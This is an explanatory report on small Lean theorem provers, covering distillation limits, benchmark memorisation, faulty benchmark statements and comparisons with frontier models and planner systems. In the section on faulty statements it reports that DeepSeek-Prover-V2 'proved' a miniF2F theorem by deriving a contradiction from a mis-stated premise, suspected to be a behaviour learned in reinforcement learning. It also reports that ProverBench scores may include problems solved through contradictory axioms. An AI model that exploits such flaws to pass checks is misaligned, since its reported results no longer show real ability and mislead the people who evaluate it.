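The 18-point gap combines the effects of Numina's teacher, general pretraining and method, and we can't separate them using these results. Numina's 0.6B model began with general pretraining that NanoProof never had, and the two systems search differently. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining a base model of the kind BFS-Prover used takes about three orders of magnitude more compute than their whole pipeline. NanoProof shows that human-written proofs and modest practice are enough to solve about half of miniF2F. BFS-Prover-V2 suggests that a well-pretrained 7B model can get above 80%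 without a stronger teacher, if its undisclosed data doesn't include output from one.

### Two ceilings on learning from a teacher

Controlled experiments are easier outside Lean, where researchers can train many small students in the same way. In September 2026, *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reported a set of them on ordinary contest mathematics. The teacher was Qwen3-8B and the students were Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Each student first learned to reason at length from a few thousand written solutions, and then went through on-policy distillation. These are average scores over three sets of problems, for the students that began with short solutions from an outside collection:

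| Student | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| 1.7B | 35.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| 0.6B | 23.8% | 29.4% | 59.1% |

"Many" means 32 or 48, depending on the problem set. The teacher scored 85.7% on one attempt.

After distillation, a student's success rate with a single attempt stayed below its earlier success rate with many attempts in all 27 combinations of training method, size and problem set. Smaller students also stayed further below the teacher. Nearly all of the improvement came from problems the student could already solve occasionally, and problems it had never solved contributed at most an eighth. The clearest exception was the 4B student on the 2026 AIME, the hardest set, where the share of problems it could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

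For a prover, the share of problems solved in many attempts matters more than the share solved in one. If distillation works the same way in Lean, a small student's pass@1,024 depends heavily on what its base model could already do. The 7B Kimina model matches its teacher on one attempt but is well behind on 1,024, which is consistent with this. But it trained on its teacher's finished proofs, which can introduce new steps more easily than token scores can.

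The second ceiling doesn't hold for provers in general, since Goedel-Prover-V2-8B outperformed its teacher. The students in the experiment probably hit it because they had no checker. Their training rewarded agreement with the teacher, whether or not the answer was right, so they had no incentive to do better than the teacher. A checker may not remove the first ceiling, though. *Solving Without Stopping* cites earlier work that found the same limit for reinforcement learning with checked answers.

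The small students also became much less likely to finish their reasoning. Within six training steps, the share of the 0.6B student's responses that did so fell from 58% to about 11%. In roughly a quarter of its unfinished test responses (on problems where this could be measured), the model had already written the correct value, typically about a fifth of the way through, and kept going. The teacher's scores gave almost no signal to stop anywhere in a response that ran on too long. This resembles the looping that a Lean user reported in Numina's 1.7B prover. The training was different, so the cause may be too, but in both cases an attempt that never reaches its final proof counts as a failure.

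### An exact checker doesn't guarantee general skill

A second controlled study did use a checker, which made no errors. In *Procedure without Judgment* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to explain the decisions of an access policy for AI agents. The policy allows or blocks each request based on ten facts about it. For example, it blocks a request to send credentials to an unknown website. The model has to name a set of facts that forces the decision, with none that are unnecessary. It never sees the policy, but it has 30 turns to try altered requests or ask whether a set of facts is sufficient. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every correct answer.

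A simple algorithm solves the task. It starts with all ten facts and tries leaving out each one in turn, dropping it for good if the remaining facts still force the decision. Arunkumar and colleagues compared this algorithm as a teacher with two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, keeping only the models' correct solutions. With 148 examples from each teacher, the algorithm's student got 69% of the test cases exactly right, and the frontier models' student got 53%. The algorithm's student did better in all three repetitions of the training. With 2,000 examples from the algorithm, the student reached 92%.

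The student that had scored 92% still gave sufficient answers 94% of the time on three policies it hadn't seen, but only 48% of its answers were free of unnecessary facts. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no training on the task and only an instruction to shrink its answers, got all 47 cases right. The student had learned a fixed routine of about ten checks, and it made ten even on a policy with three facts. A student trained on the other policies instead scored 92% on those and 28% on the original.

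Practice didn't fix this. After 25 steps of reinforcement learning, the score of the student trained on the frontier models rose from 53% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The student stopped trying altered requests and spent all 30 turns on sufficiency checks. A second run, from a separately trained copy of that student, ended at 6%.

The failure of reinforcement learning here is weak evidence about Lean, because the experiment was tiny. It used four attempts per request for 25 steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. By comparison, the 8B Goedel prover's reinforcement learning covered about 46,000 different inputs, according to *Goedel-Prover-V2*. The result on unseen policies is more relevant. Although the checker was perfect and the student's solutions were mostly right, the student learned a routine that suited the one policy it trained on. Lean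 provers train on hundreds of thousands of different theorems, so a narrow routine should be much less useful to them. But most of those theorems are contest algebra and number theory, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

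## Do the benchmark scores show proving ability beyond contest problems?

miniF2F is mostly contest algebra and number theory, like the small provers' training data. Numina left geometry and combinatorics out of Kimina-Prover's training problems. A high miniF2F score therefore shows that a prover is good at the kind of problem it trained on. Scores on most other tests are much lower.

Benchmark scores drop even within contest mathematics. CombiBench consists of 100 combinatorics problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad and university level. The 671B DeepSeek prover, which solves more than 80% of miniF2F, solved 12. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10 and the first Kimina-Prover solved 8, with 32 attempts per problem. It also lists results on FIMO, a set of 149 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical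 Olympiad. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved four, and the DeepSeek and Kimina provers solved one each. FIMO is largely algebra and number theory, so unfamiliarity with combinatorics can't be the only reason for the low scores.

### Memorised problems

A prover might also do well on miniF2F because the problems were in its training data. Most of them have been online for years, often with solutions. Developers can filter their own training sets, and Leang and colleagues did this thoroughly for Pythagoras-Prover, checking for exact matches, shared phrases, similar meanings, Lean statements that differ only in variable names, and proofs with the same sequence of tactics. But these filters, like Numina's, don't cover the data the base model was already trained on. Liu and colleagues point out that Goedel-Prover-V2 was released without its training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

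Another approach is to change the problems and see whether scores fall, as Leang and colleagues did in June 2026 with MiniF2F-ALF. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote five variants of each of the 244 test problems. It could simplify a problem, generalise it, reword it, or turn part of it into a separate lemma or proof step. It also renamed variables and changed numbers. For example, the earlier theorem that 4 ≤ 1/(ab) for positive a and b with a + b = 1 might become 1 ≤ 1/(xy) for positive x and y with x + y = 2. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, then picked the two variants least similar to each original, leaving 488 statements. Lean and a Claude model both checked that these were well formed.

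These are the results with 32 attempts per problem:

| Prover | Original problems | Variants | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 3.3 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 83.2% | 82.6% | 0.6 |

The Goedel scores on the original problems are slightly below the published ones because they come from Leang and colleagues' own runs. These scores are inferred from counts of the problems that one prover solved and another missed. For example, Pythagoras-Prover-4B solved 210 of the original problems. Goedel's 8B model missed seven of those and solved no others, so it must have solved 203. The paper reports a loss of 4.5 points for the 32B Goedel model, measured from its published score. The 671B DeepSeek prover also lost accuracy, but the paper shows its result only in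 a chart.

Leang and colleagues trained their own competing provers on variants made with the same five kinds of change, and they argue that this made their models more robust. The table doesn't support that very well, since the model that lost the least had no such training and the one that lost the most did. They also say the variants distinguish strong provers better, because the two 32B models disagree on 17 variants but only 9 original problems. But there are twice as many variants, so the rates of disagreement are almost the same (3.5% on the variants and 3.7% on the originals).

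If the provers had mostly memorised miniF2F, changing the wording and the numbers should have lowered their scores by far more than a few points. Even these losses may have causes other than memorisation, since a generalised problem can be harder than the original and a well-formed statement can be false. The share of problems that none of the four models solved rose from 9.0% to 13.9%, while the share that only some of them solved fell from 7.8% to 4.3%. A few dozen false or much harder variants would produce this pattern. The variants are still close relatives of miniF2F problems, so the results are evidence against rote memorisation but not evidence of wider ability.

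Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested five models on 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, which teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from basic axioms with only a few simple tactics. Li replaced familiar names such as `add` and `succ` with increasingly garbled strings. Each model tried every theorem five times with the original names and five times at each of five levels of garbling. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer theorems when the names were garbled. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 showed no significant change, although all five models took longer.

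DeepSeek's prover doesn't seem to need familiar names to follow a theory's logic. But the theorems were easy, and the prompt included every definition and earlier theorem. Li did not test Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover.

### Finding the answer as well as the proof

About 80% of the miniF2F problems originally required finding an answer, which the formal statement usually includes. Liu and colleagues had Lean experts rewrite these problems with two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had proved 215 of the 244 original statements, but it solved only 57 problems in the new version.

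Some of the 57 problems the model solved ask only for a proof. In two other runs, it proved 33 of the 47 problems of this kind. If it did equally well here, it solved only about 24 of the 197 problems that ask for an answer.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model from OpenAI, found all 197 answers when it worked in ordinary language. After GPT-OSS-120B wrote its answers into the statements, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 201 problems. On PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems when given the correct answers, 36 with answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and 23 with none. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of training on problems where both the answer and the proof are missing. This seems plausible, since the prover was trained on statements that already included the answer.

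They also had to check the unaided solutions by hand, because a model can fill the first gap by restating the question. For example, if the problem is to find every x with x² = 4, Lean accepts the answer "the set of all x with x² = 4", which is correct and trivial to prove.

### Faulty statements

Some benchmark problems are much easier than they look because the formal statement is wrong. The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` gives the value of one power of the fourth root of 11 and asks for another. Its premise in Lean was

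```
h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5
```

In Lean, the `1 / 4` here is a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the premise reduces to 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false premise, so a single tactic that simplifies `h` proves the theorem. The intended problem takes a little algebra. Squaring the equation gives 1/25 on the right, and multiplying by the eighth power of the root, which is 121, gives the answer, 121/25.

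In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "proved" this theorem by deriving a contradiction from the premise. Kimina-Prover had not solved it. Numina's team had already corrected eight miniF2F problems but missed this one, and it accepted Zhu's correction the same day. Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's prover to look for such errors in problem statements. This is plausible because a proof from a contradiction earns the same reward as any other. However, one problem changes a miniF2F score by only 0.4 percentage points.

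The thread was mainly about ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, which had more serious errors. About a third of the file used `axiom`, a command that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. In the file, these facts were axioms about every linear function, including the one that is always zero, which implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser posted a very short derivation of a contradiction from these axioms. Rute warned that DeepSeek's score might include problems its model had solved by exploiting such contradictions.

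Errors can also make a benchmark harder. Another ProverBench problem gives the remainder when a product is divided by a prime p, but its formal version is false for p = 2, so no prover can solve it. In miniF2F, an equation from a 2021 American contest is awkward to prove because Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the proof has to deal with cases that a contestant would ignore. Other formal statements are too weak. miniF2F's original version of a 1962 olympiad problem requires only a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, not that every number in the range is a solution. Liu and colleagues repaired about 15 mismatches in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO. With this many errors, a difference of one or two points between provers tested on different versions of a benchmark means very little.

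### Algebra, category theory, physics and analysis

Four groups have tested all three provers on mathematics further from contests. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) contains algebra problems at three levels, from textbook exercises to PhD qualifying exams and beyond. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 theorems from category theory, an abstract subject about mathematical structures and the maps between them. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 physics problems from college textbooks and competitions. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 analysis exercises, each stated once with the standard definitions in Mathlib and once with a textbook's own.

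The numbers in brackets are model sizes for the provers and attempts per problem for the general models, all of which date from 2025:

| Test | Attempts by provers | DeepSeek | Goedel | Kimina | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, textbook | 64 | 62.7% (671B) | 48.7% (32B) | 36.0% (72B) | o3, 51.3% (64) |
| Algebra, graduate | 64 | 3% (671B) | 2% (32B) | 2% (72B) | o3, 3% (64) |
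| Algebra, PhD exam and beyond | 64 | 0% (671B) | 0% (32B) | 0% (72B) | all 0% (64) |
| Category theory | 32 | 9% (671B) | 5% (32B) | 2% (72B) | Claude Opus 4.5, 12% (4) |
| Physics, with a physics library | 16 | 14.5% (7B) | 13.0% (8B) | 12.5% (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.5% (16) |
| Analysis, Mathlib definitions | 128 | 69.3% (7B) | 72.7% (32B) | 50.0% (8B) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 70.0% (8) |
| Analysis, textbook's definitions | 128 | 41.3% (7B) | 49.3% (32B) | 22.0% (8B) | GPT-5.1, 52.0% (8) |

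The provers can do more than contest problems. They prove many undergraduate exercises in algebra and analysis, and DeepSeek's large prover beat every general model tested on the algebra exercises. Nearly every attempt at the graduate-level problems failed, though PhD students and postdocs in algebra solved 73% of them and 21% of the hardest set, working in ordinary language with about half an hour per problem.

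Jiang and colleagues examined why the provers failed at the graduate level. Experts read one attempt by each model at every problem and judged the informal argument separately from the Lean proof. DeepSeek's prover had a correct argument for 39 of the 100 problems, Goedel's for 48 and Kimina's for 35, but hardly any of these arguments became valid Lean proofs. Of the 39 Lean proofs that DeepSeek's prover wrote after a correct argument, 35 misused Mathlib or cited theorems that don't exist, 36 made errors in Lean itself, and only three departed from the argument. In these cases, the immediate obstacle was usually writing the argument in Lean.

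The prover's mathematics was also weaker than that of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that had a correct argument for 71 problems but produced no valid Lean proof. R1 sometimes found and repaired a flaw in its reasoning, whereas the prover tended to start again or change its wording without fixing the logic. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with both, did about as well as the prover. The prover's extra training apparently taught it Lean without making it much better at this kind of mathematics.

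If Mathlib is the obstacle, searching it should help. Xu and colleagues gave general models a Mathlib search tool, an informal description of each problem and up to four rounds of work with Lean's error messages. On category theory, GPT-5.2 scored 7% with four independent attempts and 24% with this setup. Gemini 3 Pro scored 8% with four independent attempts, 12% with error messages but no search, and 20% when search was added. The specialised provers had no search tool in this comparison, so having one might reduce their disadvantage.

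The physics results suggest that search wouldn't close the whole gap. Li and colleagues built a library of units and physical laws, and tested each model with and without it. Without the library, the three small provers scored between 9.0% and 11.5%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 2.0%. With it, the provers gained only 3 to 3.5 points, while Gemini rose to 39.5% and Claude to 34.5%. The general models were far better at using a library they had not trained on. (On the 34 hardest competition problems they solved none even with the library, and the small provers solved one to three each.)

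### Unfamiliar definitions

Taylor and colleagues' test isolates this weakness best, because the mathematics is the same in both versions. The exercises come from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many standard objects from scratch. A simple made-up example is a new type of natural number:

```
inductive MyNat where
  | zero : MyNat
  | succ : MyNat → MyNat
```

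`ring` proves that a + b = b + a for Lean's ordinary natural numbers. It doesn't work for `MyNat` until someone has defined addition and proved its basic laws, so a model that relies on such tactics has a lot more to prove there.

The 32B Goedel model scored 23 points lower with the textbook's definitions than with Mathlib's. The 7B DeepSeek and 8B Kimina models each lost 28 points, and the 8B Goedel model lost 33. The general models mostly lost less, with GPT-5.1 dropping 13 points, Gemini 3 Pro 15 and DeepSeek-V3.2 23. Size seems to help, since Goedel's 32B model beat its 8B model by 12 points on the textbook's definitions but by only 2 on Mathlib's. The larger model also used the definitions in its prompt. Removing them cut its score from 49.3% to 30.0%, while Kimina's fell only from 22.0% to 20.0%.

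In Li's renaming study, by contrast, DeepSeek's prover coped well with strange names, but the prompts included every earlier theorem about the renamed objects. Taylor and colleagues supplied little beyond what Lean needs to read each statement, so the prover had to work out many basic facts for itself. The missing facts probably matter more than the unfamiliar names.

The same difficulty arises in research mathematics. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) collects 613 main theorems from six Lean projects, including one that is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. With 128 attempts at each theorem, the 7B DeepSeek prover proved 8.8%. When the prompt also included the minor lemmas that people had written along the way, it proved 14.7%. Adding an informal proof instead raised the 8.8% to 10.3%. The proofs the prover found in that setting averaged 6 lines, while the human proofs of all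 the theorems averaged 16.6, so the theorems it proved were probably among the easier ones.

### Outdated versions of Lean

Some of these failures may be due to differences between Lean versions. Tests of the DeepSeek and Goedel provers usually run on Lean 4.9, and Kimina-Prover was trained on 4.15. A proof that uses a theorem's old name fails in the same way as one that uses an invented name. Xu and colleagues ran their category theory test on the Mathlib release for Lean 4.19, which may have put the provers at a disadvantage against newer general models. In *great 8b models for generating lean proofs* (February 2026), Cha reported that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had failed on three elementary lemmas about sets and lists in Lean 4.27. Cha proved all three by hand. Either the Lean version or the unfamiliar subject could explain the model's failures.

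Differences in Lean version can't explain all of these results. The small provers scored well on the Mathlib half of Taylor and colleagues' test, so they could write working proofs in that setup, but they did much worse once the definitions changed. Two of Poiroux and colleagues' projects, on Fermat's Last Theorem and on a theorem of Carleson in analysis, use the same version of Lean. Models did worse on the Carleson project, where no model proved more than 2.7% of the theorems and the human proofs are about twice as long.

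Jiang and colleagues suggest giving provers a tool that looks up Mathlib theorems and their types. If the tool searched the installed version of Mathlib, it would help with both renamed and invented theorems. It would be less useful for a new project with its own definitions, where many of the lemmas a prover needs don't exist yet.

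## How do the small provers compare with frontier models, alone and in combination?

In April 2025, specialised provers wrote Lean far better than general-purpose models did. The team behind *Kimina-Prover Preview* compared its 72-billion-parameter model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini on the miniF2F test set, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | All 244 problems | 20 olympiad problems | 15 AIME problems |
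|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | 68.85% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.70% | 1 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 24.59% | 0 | 1 |

(One passage of the team's report names o3, a stronger model, but the table and a later passage name o3-mini.)

The small Kimina models were ahead too, with even the 1.5B model scoring 56.2% with the same 32 attempts. Both general models could solve all 15 AIME problems in ordinary language, so their difficulty was with Lean rather than the mathematics. OpenAI's model tended to give informal answers, which Lean can't check, while Gemini often hallucinated and produced invalid proofs.

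The gap remained in October 2025 for models working without help. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on NuminaMath-LEAN (total)*, a page that collects published results, lists scores of 5% for Claude Sonnet, 28% for DeepSeek's prover and 31% for Kimina-Prover on Numina's collection of formal problems. Kimina may have had an advantage on problems that Numina had assembled. But Ax-Prover, an agent that can use Lean while it works, scored highest, at 51%.

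### General models with tools

By 2026 most tests of general models allowed this kind of access. In June, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues measured both pass@k, where a model starts afresh on each attempt, and refine@k, where it can keep revising one proof. With refine@32, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of a subset of miniF2F, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86% of a subset of miniCTX, which draws its theorems from real Lean projects.

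The best recent comparison is Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a set of 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. Lean experts formalised the statements, and others reviewed them. A model has 40 turns in which to search Mathlib and run Lean code, and it can submit one final proof. These are some of the results as of 29 October 2026:

| Model | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
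|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 |
| Aleph Prover | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99 | $0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 26 | $0.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 16 | $2.30 |

Progress within 2026 was very fast. Google's February model solved 26 problems, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 99 at the same average cost.

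None of the small provers of 2025 is among the 54 entries, so this isn't a direct comparison. The entry closest to them in size is probably Qwen 3.8 27B, Alibaba's general model, which wasn't built for Lean. A specialised prover of that size might well do better. But the 2025 provers solved at most 3 out of 100 graduate-level algebra problems in the previous section, and those problems are probably of similar difficulty.

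Low scores on ProofBench are also hard to interpret, because many of the weaker models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything, despite repeated warnings that time is running out. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16, but nearly all the proofs it submitted were valid. Vals AI also describes models repeatedly searching for a theorem that doesn't exist. The small provers similarly tend to cite nonexistent theorems.

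### PutnamBench after the small provers

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved between 43 and 86 PutnamBench problems, depending on how much compute it used, and Pythagoras-Prover later solved 93. By the end of 2025, fairly simple agents had already solved far more. The best of several agent set-ups in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* found 213 proofs.

A much stronger specialised prover appeared in December 2025. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company ByteDance built around a trained Lean prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes a whole proof before getting feedback from Lean, whereas ByteDance's prover writes one lemma at a time and runs it in Lean. The system stores each lemma that Lean accepts, so the prover can reuse it without writing it out again. The prover can also search Mathlib for theorems with a similar meaning and run Python to test a claim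 on examples.

Each attempt may use up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. A prover that runs out can write a summary of what it has tried and start again from that. Chen and colleagues tested it with eight runs of up to eight attempts:

| Prover | PutnamBench (660) | Graduate algebra (100) | Algebra at PhD exam level and beyond (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 86 | 2 | 0 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 | 57 | 10 |

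(They list Goedel's 86 under 64 attempts, but its makers used 184, with corrections.)

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with these tools. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Average tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and average length fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The prover also searched Mathlib less often even as its scores kept rising, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned some of what it used to look up. This is encouraging for training provers in new subjects, because practice seems to have taught the model facts about the library as well as tactics.

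With a planner (described in the section on planners below), the full system solved 580 of the 660 problems. It also proved 11 of the 12 problems on the December 2025 Putnam exam within nine hours. Those problems were new, so the model can't have seen solutions in training. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver, a group of cooperating agents from Axiom Math, proved all 12, eight of them by the end of the competition. AxiomProver's proof of the first problem took 110 minutes, about 7 million tokens and 652 lines of Lean.

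When Xue (2026) asked on the Lean forum in January for the strongest prover with open code and weights, Thomas Zhu ruled out ByteDance's Seed-Prover because it was not available to download. He suggested Hilbert, another system with a planner.

### Leanstral 1.5

On 2 July 2026, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) announced a stronger open model that is free and solves every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench. It also solves 87 of the 100 graduate algebra problems and 34 of the 100 at PhD exam level and beyond. On tasks from the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, it scored 43.2 with eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model, scored 39.6 at seven times the cost.

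Leanstral has 119 billion parameters, but only about 6 billion are active for each token, because a small component selects a few blocks of parameters to use. The active parameters largely determine the arithmetic per token, so Leanstral does about a fifth as much as Goedel's 32B model. But the selection changes from token to token, so the machine normally has to keep all 119 billion parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 238 gigabytes, nearly four times the 64 gigabytes for the Goedel model. Leanstral is therefore not small in the sense that the 2025 provers are, and it won't fit on an ordinary laptop.

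Leanstral doesn't prove that 6 billion parameters are enough, because total size also affects how much a model can know. A model with 119 billion parameters can store far more of Mathlib than one with 6 billion, even if it uses only part of that knowledge at a time.

Mistral AI trained Leanstral in three stages: further general training on relevant material, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used two settings. In one, the model submits a proof or disproof of a theorem, gets Lean's feedback and tries again. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and uses Lean to check which goals remain. Mistral AI doesn't say where the training data came from. A larger model may have written much of it or none, so we can't use Leanstral to settle whether a strong prover needs to learn from a stronger model.

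Leanstral benefits a great deal from longer attempts. These are its PutnamBench results with eight attempts per problem:

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

Leanstral's lead over the small provers probably doesn't come mainly from using more compute. Its eight attempts of 200,000 tokens total at most 1.6 million tokens per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2 used about 12 million per problem to solve 86, according to averages reported in the Pythagoras-Prover paper. If compute is crudely measured as tokens multiplied by active parameters, Leanstral solved 244 problems with about a fortieth of Goedel's compute. This measure ignores the extra compute needed to attend to long contexts, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Leanstral's total size, training data or practice with tools could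 explain its lead, but the published results don't show how much each contributes.

### Longer proofs and new theorems

PutnamBench can no longer separate the best systems, since Aleph Prover has solved all of it. The Lean community now runs a harder test called lean-eval, which includes the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. According to Lean's introduction to the test, the problems should mostly be known theorems that are hard to formalise. Most were meant to be out of reach for the frontier models available at launch.

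In an early snapshot of Lean's leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 problems. By mid-October 2026, Axiom Math's prover had solved 264. A team called Humanfia was just behind on Lean's updated list, with 262. Its recent entries credit Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which split each theorem into parts and prove the parts in parallel. (The number of problems grew between the two snapshots, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

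Humanfia's proof of a 2013 theorem about three-dimensional spaces contains 5,271 Lean files and takes almost three hours to check on a four-processor machine. People built the software that coordinates the models, prepared the starting material and chose which outside code the run could use, but they didn't write the proof. By comparison, the proofs that DeepSeek's 7B prover found in research projects averaged six lines.

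Frontier models have also proved new theorems, and some of these proofs have Lean versions. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof along with its result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). A month later, it released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). In December it added a Lean proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean theorem covers one counterexample, and OpenAI's six papers on the subject go further (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

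These results are far beyond anything the 2025 provers have done, with or without a planner.

### What the makers of the small provers did next

There is less evidence about whether the original three groups still train small provers. DeepSeek's next prominent proof model, DeepSeekMath-V2 of November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues credit it with a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam exam. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*'s two lead authors, Ren and Shao, also worked on DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek's entries on ProofBench are all general models.

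Project Numina has since built a benchmark, *Live Lean Triathlon*, which tests models given a bare statement, a sketch of the proof, or a detailed plan called a blueprint. It checks whole folders of Lean files, which is closer to how people formalise mathematics than miniF2F's single statements are. Mistral AI's comparisons include Goedel-Architect, which can work with or without guidance in ordinary language. Judging by its name, it seems to come from the Goedel team.

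This suggests a shift towards general models and larger systems, though any of the three groups could still release another small prover. Other groups have continued work on small provers with Pythagoras-Prover and Gobble-Prover.

### A large planner with a small prover

A small prover might still be useful as part of a larger system. DeepSeek used its general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan proofs for a 7B prover, mainly to make training data. Several later systems divide the work the same way whenever a user asks for a proof.

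Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, gives a full description of one. By default, Goedel-Prover-V2 is the prover and GPT-5, OpenAI's frontier model of August 2025, is the planner. The system works as follows:

1. Goedel-Prover-V2 tries to prove the theorem directly. It makes up to 32 passes, with two corrections in each.
2. If that fails, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model describes theorems that might help, and a search tool looks for matches in a database.
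3. GPT-5 uses the matches to write a sketch like DeepSeek-V3's, with `sorry` in the gaps.
4. Lean checks that the statements are well formed and that together they imply the theorem. If they don't, GPT-5 revises the sketch.
5. A program turns every `sorry` into a separate theorem, and the procedure starts again at step 1 for each. A hard subgoal can get its own sketch, and so on for up to 20 levels.
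6. If GPT-5 can't repair a sketch, or a branch gets too deep, the system goes back to an earlier theorem and asks for a different plan.
7. Once every subgoal has a proof, the program pastes the proofs into the sketches.

Davis's example is the theorem that for any n, there is a prime number greater than n. GPT-5's sketch defines P as the product of all the primes up to n. Of its five subgoals, two make the same trivial claim that this product exists, and the last repeats the theorem. The other two contain Euclid's argument that P + 1 has a prime divisor and that any such divisor is greater than n. The theorem follows easily from these two. The small prover has to do some work to prove them, but the idea of looking at P + 1 came from GPT-5.

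Without the sketches, Davis's system scores 90.4% on miniF2F, which is Goedel-Prover-V2's own score with self-correction. Davis calls the improvement with sketches significant.

Hilbert, a similar system from Apple, combines a general model, a specialised Lean prover, a verifier and a search tool. Davis reports that it solved 99.2% of miniF2F and 70.0% of PutnamBench. The latter is 462 problems, more than five times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 solved alone. Planning doesn't always help this much. DSP+, which builds on the earlier Draft, Sketch, and Prove method, solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 128 attempts at each, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*.

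Seed-Prover 1.5 also has a two-part planner. A general ByteDance model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a separate sketch model turns it into Lean lemmas. ByteDance trained the sketch model to produce at least three lemmas per sketch and penalized it if any was false. It used the model that writes informal proofs to find false lemmas, because this took less compute than using the Lean prover to disprove them.

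### Doing without the specialised prover

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta Prover, a comparable system with no specialised prover. An unmodified Gemini 2.5 Pro both plans the proof and fills the gaps. Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test set, including 17 of the 20 olympiad problems. An earlier version of the same Gemini model scored 37.70% in Numina's test with 32 independent attempts.

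The difference shows that much of Gemini's earlier weakness came from small, fixable problems with Lean. Gemini often identified the theorem it needed but got its Mathlib name wrong. When Lean reported an unknown name, Delta Prover searched for similar ones and added them to the next prompt. General models also tended to write in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, so the prompt told Gemini to use Lean 4. It also included instructions for common tactics, such as `linarith` and `ring`, and for formatting. These prompts gave Gemini information that a specialised prover learns from its training data.

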